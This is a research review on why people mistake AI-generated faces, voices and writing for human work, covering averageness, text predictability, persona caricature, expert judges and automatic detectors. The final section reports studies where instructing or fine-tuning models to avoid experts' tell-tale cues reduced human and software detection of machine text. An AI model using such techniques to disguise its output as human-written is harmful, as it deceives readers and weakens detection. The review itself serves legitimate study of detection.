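The people rating the faces noticed enough to tell real faces from generated ones. A program that used only their 14 ratings classified faces with 94% accuracy, whereas the best judge reached 80%. Judges may have expected machines to make misshapen faces, as earlier generators often did, which would explain why they so strongly took good proportions as a sign that a face was human.

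### How much averageness matters

Miller and colleagues' participants rated AI faces as more average than real ones, as the theory predicts. But once the other attributes were taken into account, averageness had almost no relation to whether judges called a face human. This alone is weak evidence against the typicality explanation. Averageness is supposed to make faces familiar and hard to remember, so controlling for familiarity and memorability could have hidden its effect.

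Ivory and Nightingale avoided this problem. They used software to locate 478 points on each of 1,200 faces, calculated an average real face for each combination of gender and race, and measured every face's distance from the relevant average. StyleGAN2's faces were about 13% closer to the average than real faces were. Faces from Adobe Firefly were 11% closer, although Firefly is a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that does not use truncation.

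They then asked whether judges made more mistakes about the more average AI faces. They divided the real, StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces into 24 groups by source, gender and race, and found no statistically significant trend in any group.

With 50 faces in each group, the analysis could have missed a weak effect of averageness. In all eight StyleGAN2 groups, judges were less accurate on more average faces, by about three percentage points per standard deviation. But StyleGAN2's faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than real ones, so averageness would make judges call them human about 1.5 points more often. The gap in Miller and colleagues' experiment was almost 15 points. These measurements cover face shape but not hair or skin texture, so other kinds of typicality could still matter.

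*Too good to be true* (2026), by Dunn, White and colleagues, measured averageness in a third way, using neural networks trained to recognise faces, and again found AI faces nearer the centre. How central a face was made no apparent difference to the judgements of 89 motivated participants. But 36 "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, were more likely to judge a central face to be AI.

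*Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports Dunn's conclusion that the most human-looking faces are not at the centre of face-space, where traditional theories might place them. This may be because, as the arithmetic above shows, hardly any real face is that close to the average, so someone with a good sense of how real faces vary should find such a face suspicious.

The simple version of prototype theory therefore describes the generators' output fairly well, but not how people judge it. Familiarity may explain those judgments better, since it did make faces seem human. A face can feel familiar without being close to a mathematical average.

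### Newer image generators

Miller and colleagues used images from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, and did not make new ones with a later program. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 show that the effect can occur with a newer generator but often does not.

In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o real photographs and asked it to create fictional people with the same gender, ethnicity and background. The set included Black, White, East Asian and South Asian faces in equal numbers, so the effect is not limited to White faces. The researchers adjusted the generated images' colour, contrast and blur to match the less polished photographs, so the result applies to edited images. The unedited images might have been less convincing.

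*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested Firefly faces on 172 people, who usually recognised them as AI-generated. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) found the same for White faces from a commercial service, with the hair cropped out and the colour removed.

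| Experiment | AI faces | AI faces called real | Real faces called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White | 66% | 51% |
| Kramer and colleagues | GPT-4o, fictional people | 80% | 62% |
| Kramer and colleagues | GPT-4o, celebrities | 68% | 70% |
| Kramer and colleagues | GPT-4o, celebrities beside real photographs | 44% | 62% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly, four ethnic groups | 43% | 74% |
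| Sulimani and colleagues | commercial service, White, cropped | 35% | 65% |

The celebrity experiments show how much a specific standard of comparison helps people detect AI images. When participants saw one image of a named celebrity, they could not distinguish AI images from photographs. Knowing the face well made them more inclined to answer "real" for both kinds, much as familiar-looking faces had seemed human to Miller and colleagues' participants. Other participants saw the same images beside two photographs labelled as real, and they detected the AI images more often than not.

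Ivory and colleagues also showed participants labelled examples of real and AI faces before the test, which may have corrected mistaken ideas about AI faces. That can't fully explain why participants detected the AI faces well, because Firefly's faces also seemed less realistic than StyleGAN2's in the study that Lancaster University describes.

Their participants rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones (3.18 versus 3.05 out of 5), although the larger set they came from was geometrically more average. They rated each face just after judging it, so their suspicions about a face may have influenced its rating. Still, the disagreement suggests that a face's measured averageness can be a poor guide to how typical it looks.

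In Sulimani and colleagues' memory test, participants picked which of two faces they had seen before. They did better when both faces were real (74.8% correct) than when both were AI-generated (65.5%), as face-space theory predicts. Across all trials, they recognised AI faces more often than real ones (72.9% against 66.6%), but this advantage came entirely from trials that paired an AI face with a real one. On those trials participants leaned towards the AI face, choosing it 80% of the time when they had seen it and 42% when they had not. This lean fits the finding that AI faces feel familiar.

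### Cloned and invented voices

The best evidence on voices shows that AI voices can sound realistic, but not more human than real ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of AI voice made with ElevenLabs software: 40 clones of real speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech, and 40 "generic" voices that imitated nobody in particular. Listeners heard each voice read one sentence. The researchers had removed breaths from all the recordings, including the human ones, which took away a cue that often helps people recognise AI speech.

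In one experiment, 50 listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real speakers 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners called the generic voices human 41% of the time and the real speakers 81%. A third group heard all three kinds and called 70% of clones, 72% of real voices and 39% of generic voices human. A few clones sounded more real than their originals, but each comparison used only one short recording per voice.

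The first two experiments used the same human recordings, but listeners called them human 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic voices and only 62% when they were mixed with clones. Judges apparently become more suspicious of every voice when the machine voices are convincing. It therefore isn't safe to compare a human baseline from one experiment with a machine's score from another.

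A clone copies an individual's peculiarities, so it has little reason to be more average than the original. When Ivory and colleagues tested Lavan's clones, participants rated the clones and the real voices almost equally distinctive, and again called the real voices human slightly more often. Generic voices might be expected to be closer to the average, but listeners detected them most easily. This is only weak evidence against a simple averageness account, because nobody measured how average the generic voices were.

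*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* reports a contrary result from recorded mindfulness exercises, in which participants were more likely to take unlabelled AI voices for human. The study suggests that this may be because a synthetic voice's calm delivery suits meditation. If so, how human a voice seems depends partly on what listeners expect of a speaker in that setting.

### What carries over to text

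Miller and colleagues suggest that their idea about generators favouring common patterns may also apply to text from ChatGPT. To support this explanation, researchers would have to show both that machine text is more average than human text and that judges call the more average texts human. For faces, the second link turned out to be weak or absent.

The kind of mistake judges made is more likely to carry over to text. AI and human faces differed visibly, but people took several of the differences as signs of the wrong kind of face, just as judges in the text experiments misread grammatical errors, rare word pairs or colloquial Finnish. The particular cues may not correspond, since good proportions have no obvious equivalent in a chat message.

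Text is also much harder to place in a space. Software can align two faces by their eyes and mouth and average them, and the result is still a face. Two messages have no matching points, and averaging their words would not produce a message. Researchers can count features such as sentence length, or have a language model convert each text into a list of numbers, but the position of the average text depends on the method and on whose writing they include. Ivory and Nightingale needed eight averages for faces, and a chat experiment might need different ones for students, older adults and people writing in a second language.

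The comparison is even weaker when a model plays a character. StyleGAN2 produced its faces without any instructions about who would judge them, whereas Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5's persona after trying out several. GPT-4.5 won most of its games only with that persona, so a general tendency to write average text could not by itself explain its success. To find out whether the persona made the model's writing more typical or more exaggerated, researchers would have to compare the messages it wrote in character, not its ordinary writing, with what the human witnesses wrote in the same games.

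## Is machine text closer to the human average?

Software can measure how predictable a message is, though it can't average two messages the way it averages two faces. Researchers have compared the predictability of machine and human writing for years, and chatbots' writing is usually more predictable than people's. That doesn't necessarily make it more typical of human writing, because the most predictable text a language model can produce looks nothing like what people write.

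### Measuring predictability

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it, based on the words before it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Here is a short sentence with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal |
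|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The total is 17 bits, an average of 3.4 per word. If the sentence ended with "postman" and the model gave that word a probability of 1/64, the average would rise to 4.2. Many studies instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. The cat sentence has a perplexity of about 10.6, so on average its words were as hard to predict as a choice among 10.6 equally likely words.

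The score depends on which model predicts the text and what context it is given. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) at first scored stories without giving the scoring model the writing prompt. One story consisted only of the word "Silence", and its surprisal was about 9 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), mainly because the model had no context indicating what the text was about. They then put the prompt in front of every story. Chat messages can be just as short, so scoring them would require including the conversation so far.

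### Why the most probable text is not typical

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Compared with any one sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, its probability is higher by a factor of

0.6^100 / (0.6^60 × 0.4^40) = 1.5^40 ≈ 11 million

Yet tossing 100 heads would be astonishing, because only one sequence has 100 heads, whereas about 10^28 have exactly 60. Real runs therefore contain roughly 60 heads, with an average surprisal of about 0.97 bits per toss. The run of 100 heads averages only 0.74 bits, which makes it too predictable to be typical.

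In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had already found the same pattern in human writing. They used GPT-2 to continue thousands of web pages, with different rules for choosing each word, and compared the results with the real pages.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, searching for the most probable text | 1.5 | 28.9% |
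| GPT-2, drawing from its full probabilities | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, drawing only from the likeliest words that together have 95% of the probability | 13.1 | 0.4% |

When the model searched for probable text, it often repeated one phrase until it reached its length limit. When it picked words at random according to their full probabilities, it chose too many unlikely ones and became incoherent. The same model's text could be much more or much less predictable than human writing, depending on a setting users rarely see. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid the most probable text because they try not to state the obvious.

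Meister and colleagues hypothesized from this observation that text seems natural when each word's surprisal is close to the average under the model's predictions at that point. After "once upon a", almost any word except "time" would be too surprising. When a sentence could continue in many ways, the most obvious word may be too predictable. If they are right, text that is more predictable than human writing should seem less natural. Their rule for choosing words produced stories and summaries of competitive quality with less repetition, but this doesn't show whether readers would think a person wrote them.

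The coin also shows how the two definitions of a prototype differ. A run of 100 heads is a perfect example of a run with this coin if a prototype combines a category's most frequent features, but a terrible one if a prototype is an average. People are surprised by such a run, which favours the average, at least for coins. But a small move towards the most probable sequence is hard to notice. A particular run with 65 heads looks ordinary, even though it is almost eight times as likely as one with 60.

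### Chatbots' writing compared with people's

Modern chatbots rarely get stuck in loops, so their writing is more like the run with 65 heads. In 200 texts analysed for *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), GPT-2's average perplexity was 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text. Both groups varied so much that many machine texts must have been less predictable than many human ones. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that surprisal was lower on average in AI essays than in human ones, and varied less. Human writers seem to mix the obvious with the unexpected more than models do.

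Not every comparison finds a clear difference in predictability. *Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023) examined text from 15 models and found that text from the larger ones, such as GPT-3, had perplexity close to that of human text. Machine text can also be more predictable than human text without being more ordinary in every way. The machine texts in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* were harder to compress than the human ones, perhaps because the models used a wider vocabulary while choosing predictable continuations.

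Training a model to sound human doesn't necessarily bring its predictability closer to people's. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) trained three models to rewrite AI text in a human style. The human reference texts had a perplexity of 23.7. Rewrites by two small models came close, at about 27, but those by Mistral-7B, a larger model, scored only 9.0. Mistral-7B's rewrites were far easier to predict than the human texts, even though their style no longer resembled an AI's.

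### How people's preferences could favour familiar text

Part of the reason may be the human ratings that developers use in post-training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They expect this bias from psychology, since people tend to like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read.

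Their model splits the reward for an answer y to a prompt x into its true quality and a bonus for being probable:

reward(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α × log P(y given x)

P is the probability under the base model, meaning the model before post-training, and α measures the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) A common form of post-training seeks high rewards but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β). Substituting the reward from above gives

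new probability ∝ P(y given x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

Without the bias, the exponent is 1, and answers of equal quality keep their relative probabilities. With it, the exponent exceeds 1, and probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones. Suppose a base model produces two equally good jokes about coffee, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. An exponent of 2 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and an exponent of 5 changes it to 88% and 12%. As the exponent grows, the model ends up producing only the first joke, just as the biased coin would produce 100 heads.

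*Verbalized Sampling* measured α on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an α of 0.57 when one base model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when another did. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was fairly probable compared with that rival than when it was fairly improbable.

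Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. The more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. The researchers' other check didn't hold quality constant either. In that check, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four collections of preferences. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the preferences in one of the collections.

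The measured bias is also easy to overestimate. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers measured α using the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.57/200 on the total. If β is 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, which would hardly change anything. For a joke of 20 tokens, the exponent is about 1.29, enough to turn the 60–40 split into 63–37. A bias of this size could narrow a model's writing a little, but other parts of training would have to contribute to cause the extreme repetition that users see.

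As a remedy, the researchers propose asking the model for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Post-training therefore hides much of a model's variety without removing it, and a well-chosen prompt can bring some of it back.

### Two model families followed through training

The developers of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, released a copy of their model after each stage of training, which let Nik Khah and Bahreini see where in training the writing becomes more predictable. They had every copy write very short stories for the same ten prompts, then used the other family's base model to measure how surprising the stories were. After post-training, OLMo-2's stories had 7.0% to 9.2% less surprisal per token than its base model's stories. The drop for Zephyr was 24% to 25%, roughly like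 going from eight equally likely choices per token to five.

Nearly all of the drop came when the models were trained to imitate example answers. The next stage, training on preferences between answers, slightly reversed it. This counts against typicality bias as the main explanation, since any such bias in the preference data could only have an effect in the later stage. Preference training did make the stories more predictable to each family's own finished model, so it may have reinforced that family's own style instead of making the writing more predictable in general.

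The study did not include stories by people. If a base model's stories were less predictable than human ones, as GPT-2's were when it sampled from its full probability distribution, making them more predictable could have brought them closer to the human average.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether the same training makes models prefer predictable writing. Each copy judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. When asked which story was better, no trained copy favored the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than its base model did. But the test used only ten prompts, so the results don't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

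The results were worse for the word "creative." Both base models almost always rated a story as more creative than the same words in random order, but the trained copies did not do so reliably, and one of them chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Training also made the models more sensitive to a story's length and, in some cases, to whether it came first or second. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

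A model's writing can be uniform without being predictable, since the model could give the same odd answer every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures uniformity as the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. Three of the four chatbots tested on survey questions had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

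On programming problems, however, two of the four models wrote more varied programs than people did. Skobelev and colleagues also show mathematically that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on only a few examples can leave it either too uniform or too varied. With enough human data, all four models moved towards the human level of variety, which took about 3,000 examples for the survey questions. Low variety is common in chatbots, but training on enough human examples can correct it.

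### A Turing test with a machine as the judge

Texts can differ in more than predictability. In November 2025, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained a classifier to separate real social-media replies from imitations, using whatever differences it could find. Nine models with publicly available weights, most of them small, imitated particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. After the researchers improved the prompts and trained some of the models further, it was still right about 70% to 80% of the time.

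Models without post-training were harder to detect than chatbots, which suggests that, in these replies, post-training moves a model's writing further from what people write. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than those with about 8 billion. Differences in emotional tone were among those that lasted longest.

Describing a user to the model did not help, and sometimes made its replies easier to detect. Showing it ten of the user's real replies helped, as did adding relevant earlier posts. But sounding human was a different goal from saying what the person would have said. When each model wrote 20 replies to the same message, the reply that a classifier rated most human was also the closest in meaning to the real reply hardly more often than chance would produce.

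No people judged these replies. Text that a classifier can detect may still seem more human to people than human text does, as GPT-4.5's text did in live games. The descriptions also summarised real users, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona prompt described a character chosen to convince strangers.

### Caricature

A description of a person may fail because it lists whatever is distinctive about them, which the model then overuses. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) calls the resulting text a caricature if it can be distinguished from what the model writes for an unspecified "person" and it exaggerates the persona's defining characteristics at the expense of the topic.

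They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 different personas. To measure exaggeration, they first had it write as each persona with no topic and about each topic with no persona. The words that set these two kinds of text apart define a scale, on which each comment has a position s:

exaggeration = (s(persona and topic) − s(topic only)) / (s(persona only) − s(topic only))

A comment scores 0 if it reads like anyone's comment on the topic and 1 if it reads as if there were no topic. For example, GPT-4 wrote about identity when asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics. Scores were highest for nonbinary, conservative and several non-white personas, and lowest for men and women. They were also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific questions.

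Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments only with its own defaults, so their scores can't show whether a simulated conservative is more conservative than real conservatives. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bisbee and colleagues compared personas' answers to a political survey with people's. The averages were similar, but within subgroups the personas were more partisan than the real respondents.

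Michailidis and colleagues suggest this is because a survey records where people stand on an issue but not necessarily how much they care, and a persona prompt turns each answer into a permanent instruction. In their simulated social network, personas based on real survey respondents almost completely avoided the other party. Adding non-political interests to the prompts did not reduce this polarisation, but after the researchers removed a few openly partisan statements, the personas formed far more ties across party lines, close to the level in real networks.

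A prompt that mentions slang and short answers might have a similar effect in a Turing test. The model could use both in every message, while a real 19-year-old sometimes writes a long, careful one. The model would then be unusually consistent, which would help it seem human on the prototype account, and possibly exaggerated as well. But adding detail to a description can also make simulated personas less distinct from one another, as *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, 2026) found.

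### Predictability and judgments of humanness

The prototype account holds only if machine text is close to the centre of human writing. Chatbots' default output is mostly more predictable than human text, so it fits the account if the centre is the combination of the most frequent features, but fits badly if the centre is the average, which it overshoots. In live games, GPT-4.5 wrote in character, and the evidence on caricature suggests that a persona can make a model exaggerate. In the poetry experiment, default output was judged human more often than the poets' own work, so predictability may matter more there.

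No study has yet measured how typical each text is of human writing and shown that judges call the more typical ones human. The closest results conflict. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, readers were slightly more likely to call a profile machine-written if it contained rare word pairs, which suggests that predictable wording seemed human. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (2024), by contrast, the texts that human coders labelled "AI" had lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording. But some of the coders had also written the paper, and it doesn't make clear whether the perplexity scores are for the texts or for the coders' written explanations.

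Holtzman and colleagues had 20 people rate how typical each machine text was, and they also knew each text's probability. However, they combined the two measures to train a classifier and did not report whether typicality and probability were related. A text can also seem typical without readers believing that a person wrote it.

The obvious experiment is to vary a text's predictability and ask judges who wrote it, but it is hard to vary predictability alone. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories with Zephyr. Asking for improbable stories had no clear effect. Making unlikely words more common in the output worked, but some of the stories then contradicted themselves. In one, a character says that a river shown on a map has not existed for centuries, then asks how it can be missing from the map. A judge who called that story machine-written might be reacting to the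 contradiction rather than to the story's predictability.

Texts by people would avoid this problem, since they range from very predictable to very surprising while staying coherent. If judges compare texts with an average, they should most often call the moderately predictable ones human, but if their prototype combines the most frequent features, they should favour the most predictable ones.

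## Judges who can tell the difference

Most of the judges who mistook machine text for human writing were students, online workers or ordinary readers. People who know current machine writing well are much harder to fool. Their knowledge and how they gained it help us decide between the explanations.

### Specialists in nine languages

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can detect machine text at best. Their 19 judges were students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on language models, and all judged text in their native language. Even the most junior, six final-year undergraduates, had spent a year or two on research into detecting machine text. The judges averaged 87.6% accuracy on almost 9,000 examples from 16 datasets, covering nine languages and nine domains. The machine texts came from 11 models that are now old, including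 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Judges usually saw a human text and a machine text side by side and tried to pick the human one. For some datasets, they saw labelled examples first. Accuracy was between 97% and 100% for Chinese student essays, answers from the Chinese website Zhihu and Russian news, and about 80% for Arabic and Russian summaries. It was 51% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50% for single Arabic tweets. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it, and that tweets give judges few clues. Many datasets had only one judge, so some of the variation may come from differences between judges rather than between texts.

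In Levantine Arabic, the judge even called GPT-4o's tweets human more often than real ones (85% of the time versus 69%). This could be chance, since it is the only such case among eight comparisons (four dialects and two models), with about 75 tweets of each kind. But one person judged all four dialects and is unlikely to have known them all equally well.

The judges noticed that people gave more names, numbers, dates and places, and included cultural and religious details that the models left out. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood, so the judges took uniformity as a sign of a machine, much as the super-recognisers did with very average faces. They also used bullet points and other formatting to identify machine text. Wang and colleagues note that human texts may have lost their formatting during collection, so some of the judges' 87.6% accuracy may have little to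 do with writing style.

Next, the judges wrote new prompts that described these differences to the models. They thought the new texts closed the gap fully or partly in about half of cases. When they repeated the detection test on 13 datasets, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%, so they could still usually tell machine text from human text. The machine texts were still weak in cultural detail and variety.

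Ten judges also chose the text they liked best from one human text and two machine texts, or rejected all three. They preferred machine text in at least two-thirds of the cases where detection was harder, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that people tend to favour machine text when they can't identify the source. But someone picking one of the three texts at random would also pick a machine text two-thirds of the time.

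Answers to emotional questions on Zhihu provide a better test of the liking explanation. Three of four judges preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited. Yet judges could identify the human answer almost every time in the larger Zhihu dataset. People can evidently like a text without thinking a human wrote it, which is a problem for that explanation.

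### People who write with chatbots

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compared experienced and inexperienced judges. In the first of five rounds, nine freelancers each read 60 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to match their titles and subtitles. The values of d′ below are calculated from the average rates.

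| Judges | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use language models for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.13 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 4% | 3.2 |

The inexperienced judges were nearly as confident as the experts, rating their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experts. The experts were not told which answers were correct, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles across all five rounds.

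Nine people is a very small sample, but Russell and colleagues recruited four of them for their experience rather than simply picking the best scorers from a crowd. One of the first five judges, who edited machine text every day, had been almost perfect, so they looked for others with similar experience, and all four did well. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap in a 2023 experiment by Guo and colleagues, which used answers from GPT-3.5. Frequent users of language models averaged over 90%, while amateurs scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese.

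The inexperienced judges shared some wrong ideas with the people who judged online profiles for Jakesch and colleagues. They took unusual or "fancy" words as signs of a machine and expected people to write more grammatically than models do. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, which led them to wrongly accuse many human authors of using it. The experts knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes.

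This knowledge did not always carry over to another model. One expert, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but 80% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In the Claude round, this expert also mislabeled 30% of the human articles as machine-written, up from none. The majority vote was still perfect because the five experts looked for different things. One looked at invented names (most of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included an Emily or a Sarah), and another checked whether the quotations sounded natural.

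### Learning from feedback

People who write with chatbots for a living may also be unusually careful readers, so the comparison can't prove that experience made the difference. An experiment that randomly assigns the experience can. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of texts, asking them to pick the one written by a person rather than GPT-4o. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't.

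Participants began with mistaken ideas about the machine's style and readability, such as expecting its writing to be stiff, and feedback helped correct those ideas. Without feedback, they made the most errors when they felt most confident. This is better evidence for the mistaken-picture account than any comparison of experts with amateurs, although the participants were still far behind Russell's experts after improving by ten points.

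Jakesch and colleagues gave feedback to people judging freelancers' profiles, but it did not help. Those people saw one short profile at a time, whereas the Czech participants could compare the human and machine texts in each pair. Earlier attempts to train people on GPT-3's writing raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect that a book is machine-written.

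The Czech participants' accuracy did not depend on how often they used AI, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. The results probably differ because people use chatbots for different things. Russell's inexperienced group included people who used them for tasks other than writing, and someone who asks a chatbot for facts or code has little reason to study its prose.

### A large study that found no difference

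*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) had 1,054 judges, far more than either study of experts. They read news fragments and rated each on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Average scores for human and machine fragments hardly differed, and scores for all six models were close to the middle of the scale. Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell machine news from human news.

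The size of the study makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Machines wrote about 98% of the fragments. If participants saw fragments in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were about human writing, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. The published counts also conflict, since 1,054 people judging at least five fragments each would have made more than 5,000 judgments.

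Loth and colleagues report that people who were more familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). Experienced judges also did better in the other studies, but this correlation may only reflect suspicion. When nearly all the texts are machine-written, a participant who distrusts every text will score well without being able to tell human text from machine text.

The participants also had a harder task than the experts, because they judged each fragment without a human text for comparison and the models had been given persona prompts. Genre is a less likely reason for the conflict, because Wang's specialists identified the human news story in 80% to 100% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Most of Loth's participants presumably lacked the specialists' experience, but no one has tested both groups on the same texts.

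Other studies have similarly conflicting results. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and found that accuracy was mostly close to chance. But two raters identified AI-written personal statements for a physical therapy course with 97% and 99% accuracy. Seventeen readers of medical school applications were only 56% accurate with the same kind of document, so genre can't explain that difference either.

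Ramos calculated that only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above chance, but based the margins of error on the number of judges, not the number of texts they judged. Two people can therefore be right almost every time and still not count as clearly better than chance. The method suits claims about people in general, but it hides the rare judges who are very good.

Instructions can matter as much as experience. In a small study that Ramos includes, women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. They identified the partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be AI, and 52% of the time if they didn't. The messages that judges send after being warned matter too. In live tests, bizarre messages exposed machines more reliably than small talk did.

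### What software detects

Automatic detectors can show whether judges who do no better than chance are missing real differences. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages, including reviews, blogs, news, résumés and extracts from novels. Four models current in 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set. A detector gives every passage a score between 0 and 1, and these are the error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI:

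| Detector | Human passages called AI | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages only because it labeled nearly everything AI. Its developers trained it on GPT-2 text, so it too relied on outdated examples of machine writing. Pangram separated human and AI text almost perfectly, and its errors remained rare in most genres even for passages under 50 words. Short texts can therefore contain usable evidence of their origin that people overlook.

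The comparison may overstate the detectors' accuracy. All the human passages dated from before 2020, and half were extracts from novels published before 2000, so the detectors could partly have been separating old prose from new. But Pangram also did as well as the expert majority on Russell's articles, and the detector that Hager and colleagues used could usually identify the human in the same experiment where judges preferred GPT-4.5.

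Some current models still write in recognisably different ways. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right AI company for 971 of 973 texts. It did much worse with certain other models and attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 to Claude. Telling companies apart is a different task from telling machines from people, but it is only possible if the companies' models have distinct styles.

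### Which explanations gain

The feedback experiment shows that learning about models changes judges' verdicts, and Russell's experts suggest how large the change can become with practice. A fixed response to some feature of machine text should not change with learning, so this favours the idea that judges err because they have a mistaken picture of machines. The evidence does not exclude peak shift or a prototype that depends on a contrasting category, since both also allow for learning. But the experts could often name the words and habits that gave a text away, which seems more like knowledge than a shifted instinct.

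Experts might still have the fixed response, feeling the same pull as everyone else but overruling it, much as people who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal still see one as longer. Researchers can't tell from verdicts alone, but they could ask experts how human a text feels before asking who wrote it. For now, a fixed response explains verdicts poorly, even if it turns out to explain first impressions.

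A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that experience helps judges who pick machine text as human more often than human text. The inexperienced judges in these studies were mostly near chance, so the studies only show that experience helps people who would otherwise be guessing. Russell's experts read articles, not chats with a machine playing a 19-year-old who uses slang. Knowledge of language models made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's games, though that knowledge may not have included much practice with machine prose. Until experts judge those conversations, we can't be sure they would do better.

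### Tuning models against experts

Developers could also train or instruct models to avoid whatever cues the experts use. Russell and colleagues tested this by instructing o1-Pro, then a new OpenAI model, to avoid the signs their experts had described. The majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that round, although the experts were less confident.

One of the five experts caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. The expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used them often. Even an experienced judge can be misled by these cues when a new model changes its style. GPT-4.5's persona in the Turing test also used slang.

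Further training can remove more cues than instructions do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), even expert readers came to prefer a model's writing after the researchers trained it on an author's books. The same training cut the share of passages that Pangram flagged as AI from 97% to 3%.

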